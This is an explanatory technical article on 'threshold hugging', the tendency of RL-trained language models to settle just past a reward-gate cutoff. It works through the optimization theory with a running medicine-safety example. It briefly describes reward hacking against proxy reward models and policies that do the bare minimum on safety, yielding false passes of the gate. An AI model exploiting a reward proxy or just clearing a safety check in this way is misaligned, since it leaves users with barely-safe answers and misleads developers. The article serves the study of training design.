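# Threshold hugging: why optimized policies settle just past a reward cutoff

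## What a reward gate is and what hugging its cutoff means

Threshold hugging is the tendency of a model trained by reinforcement learning to settle on outputs that only just clear a cutoff in its reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earn more. Developers often build a cutoff into that reward. For example, an answer may have to reach a certain safety score before its helpfulness counts. When training works, most answers clear the cutoff, but they tend to score just above it instead of spreading over the range of safe scores.

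Such answers technically satisfy the safety rule, but only barely. Because they score so close to the cutoff, even a slight overestimate of safety can let through an answer that should have failed.

### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Two responses sampled for the same prompt may differ a good deal. Training shifts the whole distribution, so evidence of hugging comes from histograms and averages over many responses, never from a single response.

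A *reward model* is a second model that scores the policy's outputs. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model on those preferences. The model can then score text that nobody has rated, which makes large-scale training possible. But the score is only a proxy for human judgement, so a policy under enough optimization pressure may produce responses that score highly but that people do not like, a failure known as reward hacking.

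To limit this, developers compare the policy with a *reference policy*, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further away to increase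 reward.

Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. If there is also a penalty for heating, the best policy in winter is to let the room cool to about 68°F and hold it there, because that is the lowest temperature that still counts as comfortable and earns the reward.

### Gates that unlock a reward and gates that cap it

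A *gate* is a rule that changes the reward when a score, called the *gate score*, crosses a set value, called the *cutoff*. Sometimes a simple program computes the gate score, for example by counting words or running unit tests. Scoring a quality like safety usually requires a learned model, called the *gate model*.

One kind of gate makes one reward depend on another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) define it with two rewards, where r_k keeps its value if r_l is at least t and drops to zero otherwise. They use the gate to give one goal priority over another because a larger weight in the sum isn't always enough. When the less important goal is much easier, they found that the policy often maximizes it whatever the weights. The gate prevents this by keeping the easy reward at zero until the hard one reaches the cutoff t.

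*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) calls gating "a common reward design" and uses a milder form of it. A response passes if its main score, such as the share of unit tests its code passes, is at least one half. If it fails, each secondary reward is capped at the main score rather than removed.

Meta's Llama 2 chat models are an early public example with a learned gate model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses that the 0.15 cutoff flagged were unsafe (precision 0.89), but it missed about 45 percent of the unsafe responses (recall 0.55). An output that clears a gate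 without having the quality that the gate is meant to test is a *false pass*.

The other kind of gate is a cap, past which a reward stops growing. In the simplest form, the policy receives min(r, B), where r is the reward model's score and B is the cap. Caps are a defence against reward hacking, on the theory that an extremely high score is more likely to reflect a flaw in the reward model than an extremely good answer. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that lowering the cap reduced hacking in its experiments. The drawback, as *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) points out, is that excellent and acceptable answers receive the same reward.

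Unlocking gates and caps put different pressure on a policy. The reward jumps at the cutoff of an unlocking gate, so an answer that scores just below it gets none of the reward the gate controls. Under a cap, the reward rises to a ceiling without a jump and then stays flat. This gives the policy no incentive to stop there unless something else, such as a competing reward or the KL penalty, discourages higher scores.

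Some gates have no cutoff. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the model behind AI search on the Chinese platform RedNote. Its reward multiplies a weighted average of quality scores by a geometric mean of scores for requirements such as factual grounding and correct format, so a score near zero on any requirement shrinks the whole reward. The correctness gate in *What Broke & Why* (2026) also opens gradually, along a curve that reaches 0.052 for an answer with a correctness score of 0.1 and 0.172 for one with a score of 0.3.

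One reason to use a smooth gate is stability. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested a brevity reward that applied only when the reward model's score was above a hard threshold. At the thresholds it tried, these runs did worse than a smooth, multiplicative version, and the responses became too short. A smooth gate has no cutoff for a policy to hug, although a steep enough curve behaves much like one.

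### Limits on each output and limits on the average

A *per-output gate* tests each output against the cutoff. An *average constraint* limits the mean over many outputs and lets individual ones exceed it. Such constraints usually apply to a cost, where lower is better and the cutoff is an upper limit. Both may go by a name like "safety threshold", but they should lead to different patterns. A per-output gate should produce a pile-up of outputs just past the cutoff, while under an average constraint the mean should sit at the limit, with outputs on both sides of it.

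*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a project can move from a limit on each response to a limit on the average. It first required every response to have a harm cost of zero or less. This is hard to guarantee for all possible responses with reinforcement learning, so the requirement was replaced with a limit on the expected cost, plus an adjustable term to make the limit stricter or looser.

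Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object to that replacement in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their smallest example has two responses, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe. They then took a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint made it no safer, but training that penalized each violation separately reduced the number of unsafe responses.

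This slack is sometimes useful. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited the average length of a model's answers but deliberately set no limit on individual answers, since an olympiad problem needs more room than simple arithmetic. The average length during training settled near the budget. In later tests, a model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) averaged 3,976 tokens per answer on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 1,556 on the easier MATH benchmark. There is no reason to expect the lengths of those answers to cluster at 2,000.

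A constraint is *active* if the optimum lies exactly at its limit, so that relaxing the constraint would raise the reward. The *Lagrange multiplier* is the weight that training places on the constraint. Training raises this weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. At the optimum, the multiplier equals the reward gained per unit of relaxation.

### A running example

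Suppose a language model answers questions about medicines, and a gate model gives each answer a safety score g. A dose with no warnings scores low, each added caution raises the score, and a flat refusal scores very high. Cautions also make the answer longer and less clear, so suppose helpfulness falls as g rises and equals 1 − 0.5g. The reward equals helpfulness if g is at least 0.8, and zero otherwise.

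| Gate score g | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 0.605 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The straight line simplifies a real conflict. Dai and colleagues note that a model that refuses to answer can count as safe while helping no one. The scale for g has no upper limit. If g could never exceed 1, a cluster of answers scoring between 0.8 and 1 might only mean that training had pushed safety as high as it could go.

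The table suggests that training will push scores toward 0.80, where the reward is highest. An answer that scores 0.79 instead of 0.80 loses the full 0.60, while one that scores 0.81 loses only 0.005. This difference favors leaving some margin above 0.80 when a policy cannot control its scores exactly.

With the same numbers, the gate gives a different result from a constraint on the average score. If half of the answers score 0.3 and half score 1.3, the mean is 0.8. Under a rule that required only a mean of at least 0.8 and rewarded every answer by its helpfulness, this policy would earn 0.60 on average, the same as one whose answers all score 0.8. Under the per-output gate it earns 0.175, because half of its answers receive nothing and the others receive 0.35. The constraint on the mean is active, because lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.7 would let the average reward rise from 0.60 to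 0.65, which gives a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5.

### What counts as hugging

Before training, a histogram of g might show a broad hump centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 23 percent of answers would then clear the cutoff of 0.8. After training, hugging would appear as a narrow peak between 0.8 and 1.0, with few answers below 0.8 and hardly any above 1.2. The *margin* is the distance from the cutoff to a typical score on the permitted side. If the typical answer scores 0.9, the margin is 0.1, which is small compared with the original standard deviation of 0.4.

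The histogram from before training is essential because if the reference policy had been a cautious model whose answers already clustered around 0.9, the later histogram could look the same without any effect from the gate. A high pass rate is also weak evidence of hugging, since a policy whose answers moved from 0.5 to 1.5 passes nearly every time but has gone far beyond the cutoff.

Filtering can produce the same pattern as threshold hugging without changing the policy. If a developer keeps the original model and discards every answer that scores below 0.8, the histogram of the remaining answers is empty below 0.8 and peaks just above it. To tell whether the policy itself has changed, the histogram has to include the answers that fail.

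The best check for hugging is to move the cutoff. If a second training run, changed only by setting the cutoff to 1.2, produces scores clustered just above 1.2, the cutoff explains where the answers settle. If the scores stay around 0.9, something else explains it. Few developers will pay for a second run just to find out, so the evidence for hugging is often a comparison of scores before and after training, together with some reason to think that higher gate scores reduce the policy's reward.

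## Why the best policy under a cutoff lies on the cutoff

Suppose training could set every answer's gate score exactly. In the medicine example, helpfulness falls as g rises, so the best answer has the lowest score that still passes. That score is the cutoff, 0.8, where an answer earns 0.60.

A policy that varies its answers cannot do better. An answer earns at most 0.60, and only if it scores exactly 0.8, so the average reward reaches 0.60 only if every answer scores 0.8.

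If the developer lowers the cutoff by 0.01, the best answer moves down to 0.79 and earns 0.605, a gain of 0.005. Raising the cutoff by 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.005. The best policy stays at the cutoff as it rises to 2, where a passing answer has no helpfulness left. Above 2, a passing answer earns less than zero, so the policy does better by failing the gate.

This example has only one score and a straight line. The result is similar when the limit applies to an average, or when a policy makes a long series of decisions that affect one another, but it is harder to show.

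### The price of a constraint

The general problem is:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected cost, and d is the limit. A policy is *feasible* if its expected cost is at most d, and d − J_c(π) is its unused budget. The medicine example fits this form if the cost of an answer is −g and the limit is −0.8, so the average gate score must be at least 0.8.

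The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the solution to such a problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe give them in *Convex Optimization* for minimization problems with any number of constraints. The problem above has four conditions. In them, λ is the Lagrange multiplier and ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest.

| Condition | Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
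| Feasibility | J_c(π) ≤ d | The policy respects the limit. |
| Sign | λ ≥ 0 | Cost carries a penalty or no weight, never a bonus. |
| Complementary slackness | λ · (J_c(π) − d) = 0 | Either λ is zero or the policy uses its whole budget. |
| Stationarity | ∇J_r = λ ∇J_c | Any small change to the policy changes reward by λ times the change in cost. |

Complementary slackness is the condition behind hugging. If λ is positive, the expected cost must equal d. If some budget is left over, λ must be zero. (Both can be zero at once, when the reward happens to peak exactly at the limit.)

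The multiplier measures how much a slightly looser limit would improve the best achievable result. In the medicine example, it is 0.5. If the best policy does not reach the limit, the multiplier is zero, because loosening the limit would not improve the result.

These conditions hold at the optimum if the problem has *strong duality*. This means that, for some λ, replacing the hard limit with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost above d, and an equal credit for each unit below it, leaves the best achievable value unchanged. Under this penalty, the best feasible policy π scores J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), which is at least J_r(π) because its cost does not exceed d. But strong duality means that no policy can score more than J_r(π) under the penalty, so λ(J_c(π) − d) must be zero, which is complementary slackness.

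A common way to guarantee strong duality is to check two things: that the problem is convex, and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Language-model training with a KL penalty passes the first check if one treats the policy as a free choice of probabilities. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work through this case with a limit on average harm. For any fixed λ, the best policy is:

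π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β)

The policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with reward and shrinks with cost. Raising λ never raises the average cost. If the policy with λ = 0 is already within the budget, λ stays at zero and the average cost need not equal the budget. Otherwise, the solution has a positive λ and an average cost equal to the budget. Chittepu and colleagues call this λ a "shadow price for harmfulness".

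In the medicine example, suppose the reference policy's gate scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4, and β is 0.1. The formula then shifts the curve without changing its width. With no safety requirement, the mean falls to −0.3, because cautions reduce helpfulness. If the average must be at least 0.8, the Lagrange multiplier on the requirement rises to about 0.69 and the mean is exactly 0.8. The multiplier is larger than 0.5, the helpfulness lost per unit of gate score, because loosening the requirement would also let the policy stay closer to the reference policy and reduce the KL penalty.

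The average score of this optimal solution lies on the limit, but half of its answers still score below 0.8. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, similarly warn that the guarantee for their own constrained training method applies to an expectation over prompts, not to any single prompt or response.

### The boundary theorem

We cannot tell in advance from complementary slackness whether the Lagrange multiplier will be positive. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple condition under which the best policy must use its whole budget.

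The theorem concerns constrained Markov decision processes, the standard model for reinforcement learning with a cost limit. At each step, an agent takes an action, receives a reward, incurs a cost and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ shrinks rewards and costs with each step of delay. A language model answering a single prompt is the one-step case, where the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

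The theorem assumes that at least one policy is feasible and that every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it. Under these assumptions, every best feasible policy has an expected cost of exactly d.

A two-state example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows why. An agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing and costs nothing, or move right, which earns 1 and costs 1. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 and has a cost of −1. The average cost must be zero or less. If 80 percent of runs start on the left, the possible policies include these:

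| Probability of moving right from the left | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Always moving would be the best policy without the limit, but it exceeds the limit. Never moving stays within the limit and leaves 0.20 of the budget unused. Mixing in some of the always-moving policy raises the reward, and the mixture stays within the limit until that policy makes up 25 percent of it, which uses the whole budget.

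The general proof uses the same mixture. Suppose, for contradiction, that a best feasible policy A has unused budget. Let B be a policy that is best without the limit. By assumption B costs more than d. It must also earn more than A, because if the two earned the same, A would itself be best without the limit while respecting it, which the assumptions rule out. Now mix the two, with weight w on B and 1 − w on A. The mixture has these values:

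reward = (1 − w) J_r(A) + w J_r(B)

cost = (1 − w) J_c(A) + w J_c(B)

For any w above zero, the mixture's reward is higher than A's. Its cost is also higher, but stays within the limit d as long as w is at most (d − J_c(A)) / (J_c(B) − J_c(A)). That fraction is positive because A's cost is below d. So some mixture is feasible and has a higher reward than A, which contradicts the claim that A was the best feasible policy.

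### Why mixing works

The proof requires a policy whose reward and cost are both exact averages of A's and B's. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state does not always produce one. For example, a robot might earn 1 for pressing the same button twice. Policy A always presses red and policy B always presses blue, so each earns 1. The averaged policy picks a button at random before each press, so its two presses match only half the time and it earns 0.5 on average.

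Tossing one coin at the start and then following A or B throughout does give the right average. *Occupancy measures* turn this idea into a single policy that needs no memory of the coin. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time that it spends in each state taking each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Expected reward is then a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, with ρ supplying the weights:

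J_r(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

Cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ, and averaging two occupancy measures averages their rewards and their costs. The average is also the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is ρ(s, a) divided by the total time spent in state s. For the robot, this policy is equally likely to press red or blue first. After a red press, it always presses red again, because only policy A reaches that state.

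The proof depends on linearity. If a mixture of A and B could earn less than the weighted average of their rewards, adding a little of B to A might lower the reward, and unused budget would not prove that A could be improved.

The same argument shows that loosening the limit has diminishing returns. Take the best policy for a limit of 1 and the best policy for a limit of 3. An even mixture of the two meets a limit of 2 and earns the average of their rewards, so the best reward at that limit is at least that average. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use this property in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove strong duality for constrained reinforcement learning, given bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Each equal increase in the limit adds no more reward than the one before, and further increases add nothing once the limit allows some policy that is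 best without it.

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also derives an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier from any policy known to have unused budget. The bound is the gap between the optimal reward and that policy's reward, divided by its unused budget. In the two-state example, never moving earns 0.20 less reward than the optimum and leaves 0.20 of budget unused, so the multiplier is at most 1, which is also its exact value.

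The two-state example also shows how much the theorem depends on randomness. An agent that must always take the same action in the left state has only two options, and the feasible one leaves budget unused. Knowing the right Lagrange multiplier isn't enough to identify the best policy either. With a multiplier of 1, moving right from the left state adds 1 in reward and subtracts 1 for the budget it uses, which nets the same as staying, so every policy in the table ties. A KL penalty removes such ties, and Latham and Moharrami show that the constrained problem then has a single best policy.

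### The local version and neural networks

Training algorithms do not mix whole policies. They make small changes to a model's parameters, so Fan and colleagues also prove a local result. Consider a feasible policy with unused budget u, and change its parameters in the direction that raises cost fastest, far enough to spend a fraction f of u. For a small enough step, the reward changes by approximately:

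f · u · (∇J_r · ∇J_c) / ‖∇J_c‖²

The dot product in the brackets is positive if the reward and cost gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Using more of the budget then increases reward. For example, if the unused budget is 10, the fraction is one half and the rest of the expression equals 0.3, the step increases reward by about 1.5. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the same step reduces reward. Ordinary training for reward would then also lower the cost and move the policy further from the limit.

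Unused budget is not always wasted, because the policy may be in a region where safer behavior also earns more, even if the best policy overall lies on the limit.

Fan and colleagues show that the global theorem carries over to neural networks if the network can represent a policy that achieves the best feasible reward. Every global optimum of the network's parameters then lies on the limit. If the network cannot represent such a policy, the theorem does not guarantee this, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their behavior. The reward is not concave in the parameters and the set of feasible parameters is not convex, so training may also stop at a local optimum.

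How much this matters depends on the network. Paternain and colleagues prove that the loss from using a penalty with a limited network is at most proportional to the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy. But they note that many reinforcement learning networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent an even choice between two very different actions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it should be able to represent such mixtures more easily.

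Training can sometimes reach the global optimum even when the problem is not convex. Ding and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches it when the policy stores separate action probabilities for each state. Over T training steps, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. With more general networks, an error remains that depends on what the network can represent. With exact gradients, Fan and colleagues' algorithm brings the cost to the limit, but they do not prove that it finds the highest reward there.

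### When the theory predicts no hugging

A policy hugs the cutoff only when raising the gate score past it lowers the reward. If cautions made answers about medicines more useful, with helpfulness equal to 0.5 + 0.2g, a policy would get more reward by raising g well past 0.8. Only the KL penalty or the range of possible answers would limit how far it went.

The conflict may also begin above the cutoff. Suppose helpfulness is 1 − (g − 1.1)², so that a few cautions improve an answer and too many spoil it. Helpfulness is 0.91 at a cutoff of 0.8 and reaches 1 at g = 1.1. The best policy therefore settles at 1.1, the multiplier is zero, and raising the cutoff to 1.0 changes nothing. If helpfulness peaked at 0.85 instead, the scores would gather just past the 0.8 cutoff and look like hugging, even though the gate had no influence on where they settled.

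Sometimes a policy cannot reach the cutoff. Suppose its gate scores start with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Only about one answer in 30,000 reaches 0.8, so a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none. Every answer then earns zero, and training does not favor a score of 0.7 over a score of 0.1. An average constraint still provides a training signal here, because the penalty shrinks as the average improves, even while the policy is over the limit. But if no policy can meet the limit, the boundary theorem does not apply, and an algorithm that raises the multiplier after every violation will keep raising it.

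Gaps between the available answers have a milder effect. If a model can produce only answers that score 0.6 or 1.1, its best choice under a per-output gate at 0.8 is 1.1, and the margin of 0.3 is due to the gap rather than to caution.

The theory describes where training should end up, but a real run may stop earlier. A cautious model that starts at g = 1.5 earns a reward of 0.25 and gains 0.005 for each 0.01 that its score falls. If the developer stops training when the score reaches 1.2, the model still has a margin of 0.4, which further training would reduce.

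### Whether hugging is a fault in the algorithm

Doing the bare minimum on safety is optimal under the objective the developer wrote down, so a better training algorithm would bring the model closer to that minimum. Fan and colleagues designed their algorithm to do this. It raises the policy's cost when that cost is below the limit and lowers it when it is above. They treat any remaining distance from the limit as a shortcoming, including in their experiment, where two competing algorithms stayed well inside it.

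Some algorithms overshoot a limit or swing back and forth across it. Fixing those faults will not make a policy keep a margin from the limit if the objective penalizes that margin.

The problem is that the objective doesn't reward safety above the cutoff, so moving from 0.8 to 0.9 in the medicine example only loses 0.05 of helpfulness. A developer who thinks that trade is worth making has written a reward that doesn't match their priorities. One remedy is to raise the cutoff to 0.9, which loses the same 0.05 and makes the policy settle just past 0.9 instead. Another is to reward safety above the cutoff, but too large a bonus can favor refusals. Adding 0.6g to the reward for passing answers, for example, turns 1 − 0.5g into 1 + 0.1g, and a flat refusal then scores higher than a useful answer. A bonus that tapers off would avoid this by putting the peak at a moderate score.

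The objective also treats the gate score as if it were safety itself, so nothing in the reward accounts for errors in the score.

Even the position of the cutoff can be partly arbitrary. Latham and Moharrami point out that comparisons between responses to the same prompt reveal only differences in score. If a reward model added 0.3 to its score for every response to one prompt, it would still match the same human preferences, but a response that used to score 0.6 would now clear a cutoff of 0.8. A fixed cutoff is therefore meaningful only if the scores are calibrated separately. Requiring the policy's average score to beat the reference policy's by a set amount would cancel out such shifts, but that is a different requirement. If the reference policy was unsafe, a policy could meet it and still be unsafe.

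## How far past the cutoff a noisy policy settles

In the medicine example, a policy with exact control over its answers would get the most reward if every answer had a gate score of 0.8. A real policy samples its answers, so their scores vary even for the same prompt. If the scores averaged exactly 0.8, about half the answers would fall below the cutoff and get no reward. A noisy policy therefore gets more reward when its average score is somewhat above 0.8.

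### The best margin for a given amount of noise

Suppose the gate scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training can move μ, but σ stays fixed for now. The margin, counted in standard deviations, is:

z = (μ − 0.8) / σ

Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the share of answers that pass. The average reward is then:

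E[R] = (1 − 0.5μ) · Φ(z) − 0.5σ · φ(z)

The second term corrects for the fact that passing answers score higher, on average, than answers overall, which makes them slightly less helpful than an answer at μ.

Raising μ a little has two effects. Some answers just below the cutoff cross it, and each of them gains 0.60. The density of answers at the cutoff is φ(z)/σ, so this gain is 0.6 · φ(z)/σ per unit of μ. At the same time, every answer that already passes becomes less helpful, which costs 0.5 · Φ(z) per unit. At the best μ the two are equal:

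φ(z) / Φ(z) = 0.5σ / 0.6

The left side falls steadily as z grows, so there is exactly one solution for each σ. It has no closed form, but a computer finds it easily:

| σ | Best margin | Margin in standard deviations | Answers that fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.353 | 0.9 | 19% | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 0.277 | 1.4 | 8.3% | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.179 | 1.8 | 3.7% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.107 | 2.1 | 1.6% | 0.54 |
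| 0.01 | 0.028 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 0.58 |

The case σ = 0.05 serves as a check. Raising the mean by 0.001 moves about 8 answers in 10,000 across the cutoff, which adds 0.00049 to the average reward. The 98.4 percent of answers that already pass lose 0.0005 each, which subtracts the same amount.

The margin shrinks as the policy becomes less random, though not quite in proportion. When σ is small, nearly every answer passes, and the margin is approximately σ · √(2 ln(0.48/σ)). The square root grows slowly as σ falls, so cutting σ to a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.01, cuts the margin to about a quarter.

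Training also favors a less random policy. At any mean above the cutoff, a narrower spread earns more reward, because fewer answers fail and the mean can then move closer to 0.8. So a histogram from the middle of training may show a wide margin that later disappears. This narrowing has limits, because a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness discourages very narrow distributions, and a language model cannot predict exactly what score the gate model will give an answer it has only begun to write.

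Policies that maximize average reward still fail at the rates shown in the table. With σ = 0.05, a policy that failed less than 1.6 percent of the time would earn a lower average reward. A developer who wants fewer failures can penalize them. If a failing answer earned −1 instead of 0, crossing the cutoff would raise the reward by 1.6 instead of 0.6. The best margin would grow from 0.107 to 0.127, and the failure rate would drop to about 0.5 percent.

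### The same problem in factories

Manufacturers have long faced this calculation when filling cans. The amount a filling machine puts in each can varies. A can below the minimum weight needs rework or sells at a discount, and any product above the minimum is given away. Jordan (2006), in a dissertation at Auburn University, calls choosing the best average fill the "canning problem".

Hunter and Kartha published a version in 1977 with the same solution as the medicine example. Misiorek and Barnett (1995), in *Factors Affecting the Choice of Target for a Process*, extended it and recalculated the original for a range of standard deviations. An item brought in 67 if it was above the limit and 33.5 if it was below, and each unit of excess cost 55. The best margin was 0.03 at a standard deviation of 0.01, rose to 0.18 at about 0.2, and fell to 0.02 at 0.47.

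The margin falls at high noise levels because a very noisy policy needs a large margin to prevent failures, and at some point the excess would lower the average reward more than the failures do. In the medicine example, the margin peaks at about 0.35 when σ is near 0.42. At σ = 0.96 the best mean is the cutoff itself, and half of the answers fail. A small margin can therefore come from a very precise policy or a very noisy one, but the noisy one fails much more often. Misiorek and Barnett concluded that a manufacturer whose process becomes more variable gains little by adjusting the average and should work on reducing the variation.

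Vasermanis, Nechval and Nechval (2002), in *Optimization of Target Value for an Industrial Process*, derived the condition for any distribution that keeps its shape as its average moves, so the noise does not have to be normal. In the medicine example, the density of scores at the cutoff, divided by the share of answers that pass, must equal 0.5/0.6, where 0.5 is the helpfulness lost per unit of score and 0.6 is the reward gained by crossing the cutoff. They also point out that a manufacturer usually has to estimate σ from a limited sample, and that treating the estimate as exact can lead to serious errors.

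### Why rare scores also gather at a cutoff

In the cases discussed so far, scores stay near the cutoff because higher ones reduce the reward. A KL penalty can produce a similar cluster even when higher scores don't reduce the reward.

Without a cost limit, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty keeps only the factor for reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives a short proof. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution in this formula. The divergence is smallest when the two match, so that is also when the objective is highest.

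With a gate, a failing answer earns zero, so its factor is exp(0) = 1. If β is 0.1, a passing answer that earns 0.6 has a factor of exp(6), or about 403. Failing answers become much less likely relative to passing ones, but their probability never reaches zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where a valid output earns 1 and an invalid one earns 0. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what he calls the "filtered model", the reference policy with every invalid output removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

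To isolate the effect of the KL penalty, suppose cautions do not affect helpfulness and every passing answer earns 0.6. The optimized policy then multiplies the reference probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so these answers keep their relative proportions. Above the cutoff, the new histogram is an enlarged copy of the reference policy's upper tail. If high scores were rare under the reference policy, that tail falls steeply, and most passing answers lie just beyond the cutoff.

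For normally distributed scores, the average distance of passing answers from the cutoff is:

| Cutoff above the reference mean | Average excess of passing answers | Excess if the standard deviation is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.53 standard deviations | 0.21 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.37 standard deviations | 0.15 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.28 standard deviations | 0.11 |
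| 4 standard deviations | 0.23 standard deviations | 0.09 |

In the medicine example, the reference policy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the cutoff is only 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. Without a conflict between safety and helpfulness, passing answers would average 1.03. With the conflict and β at 0.1, they average 0.92, and about 1.9 percent of all answers fail. A less safe reference policy, with a mean of −0.4, would produce passing answers that average 0.91 even without the conflict. Someone who looked only at the passing answers after training could easily confuse the two cases.

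The failure rate might reveal the second one. When only one reference answer in 740 passes, a factor of 403 would still leave about 65 percent of answers failing after training. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor and reduces failures to about 0.5 percent. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a proof that if the reference policy never passes, the best policy is the reference policy itself. The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that produces outputs the reference policy never would, so no reward can offset it. With a pass/fail reward, the reference policy is also best if it always passes, because the reward cannot increase.

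The figures in the table assume a normal distribution, whose tail falls off faster further out. With an exponential tail, the average excess would be the same wherever the developer put the cutoff. With a heavier tail, the average excess would grow as the cutoff rose, so an extreme cutoff would produce less bunching rather than more.

They also assume that the policy can match the formula exactly. Dymetman argues that a real network usually can't, and that lowering β then tends to concentrate it on a few valid outputs instead of matching the whole filtered model. In his toy example, three of five outputs are valid. One candidate policy stays close to the filtered model but produces invalid outputs 7 percent of the time. Another puts 88 percent of its probability on a single valid output and is invalid only 2 percent of the time. For small enough β, the second scores better on the KL-penalized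 objective. If that happened in the medicine example, the gate scores would depend on which few answers the policy ended up concentrating on, and could be well above the cutoff.

Training can also target the filtered model directly. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) did this for theorem proving, using divergence measures that put more weight on covering all the correct answers. Their models proved a wider range of theorems than models trained with earlier methods. If a gate score replaced the proof checker, such a method should reproduce the reference policy's upper tail more faithfully, including any bunching at the cutoff.

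### Telling the two causes apart

The formula for the best policy can also be solved for the reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states that a response's reward, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Comparing histograms from before and after training therefore shows roughly how the reward varied with the gate score.

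An evaluator can sample many answers to the same prompt from both policies, sort them into bins by gate score g, and divide the trained policy's share in each bin by the reference policy's share. If the ratio is flat above the cutoff, training did not favor a score of 0.8 over 1.2, and the answers cluster near the cutoff because the reference policy rarely produced high scores. If the ratio falls as g rises, training pushed scores down towards the cutoff. In the medicine example with β at 0.1, the ratio at g = 1.0 is 37 percent of the ratio at 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio falls by 5 per unit of g, and multiplying this slope of −5 by β gives −0.5, the slope of the helpfulness line.

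This method needs many samples when high scores are rare. If one reference answer in 740 passes, 100,000 samples yield about 135 passing answers to divide among the bins. The method also assumes that training came close to the optimum. If a run stopped early, the ratio reflects only the changes training had made by then.

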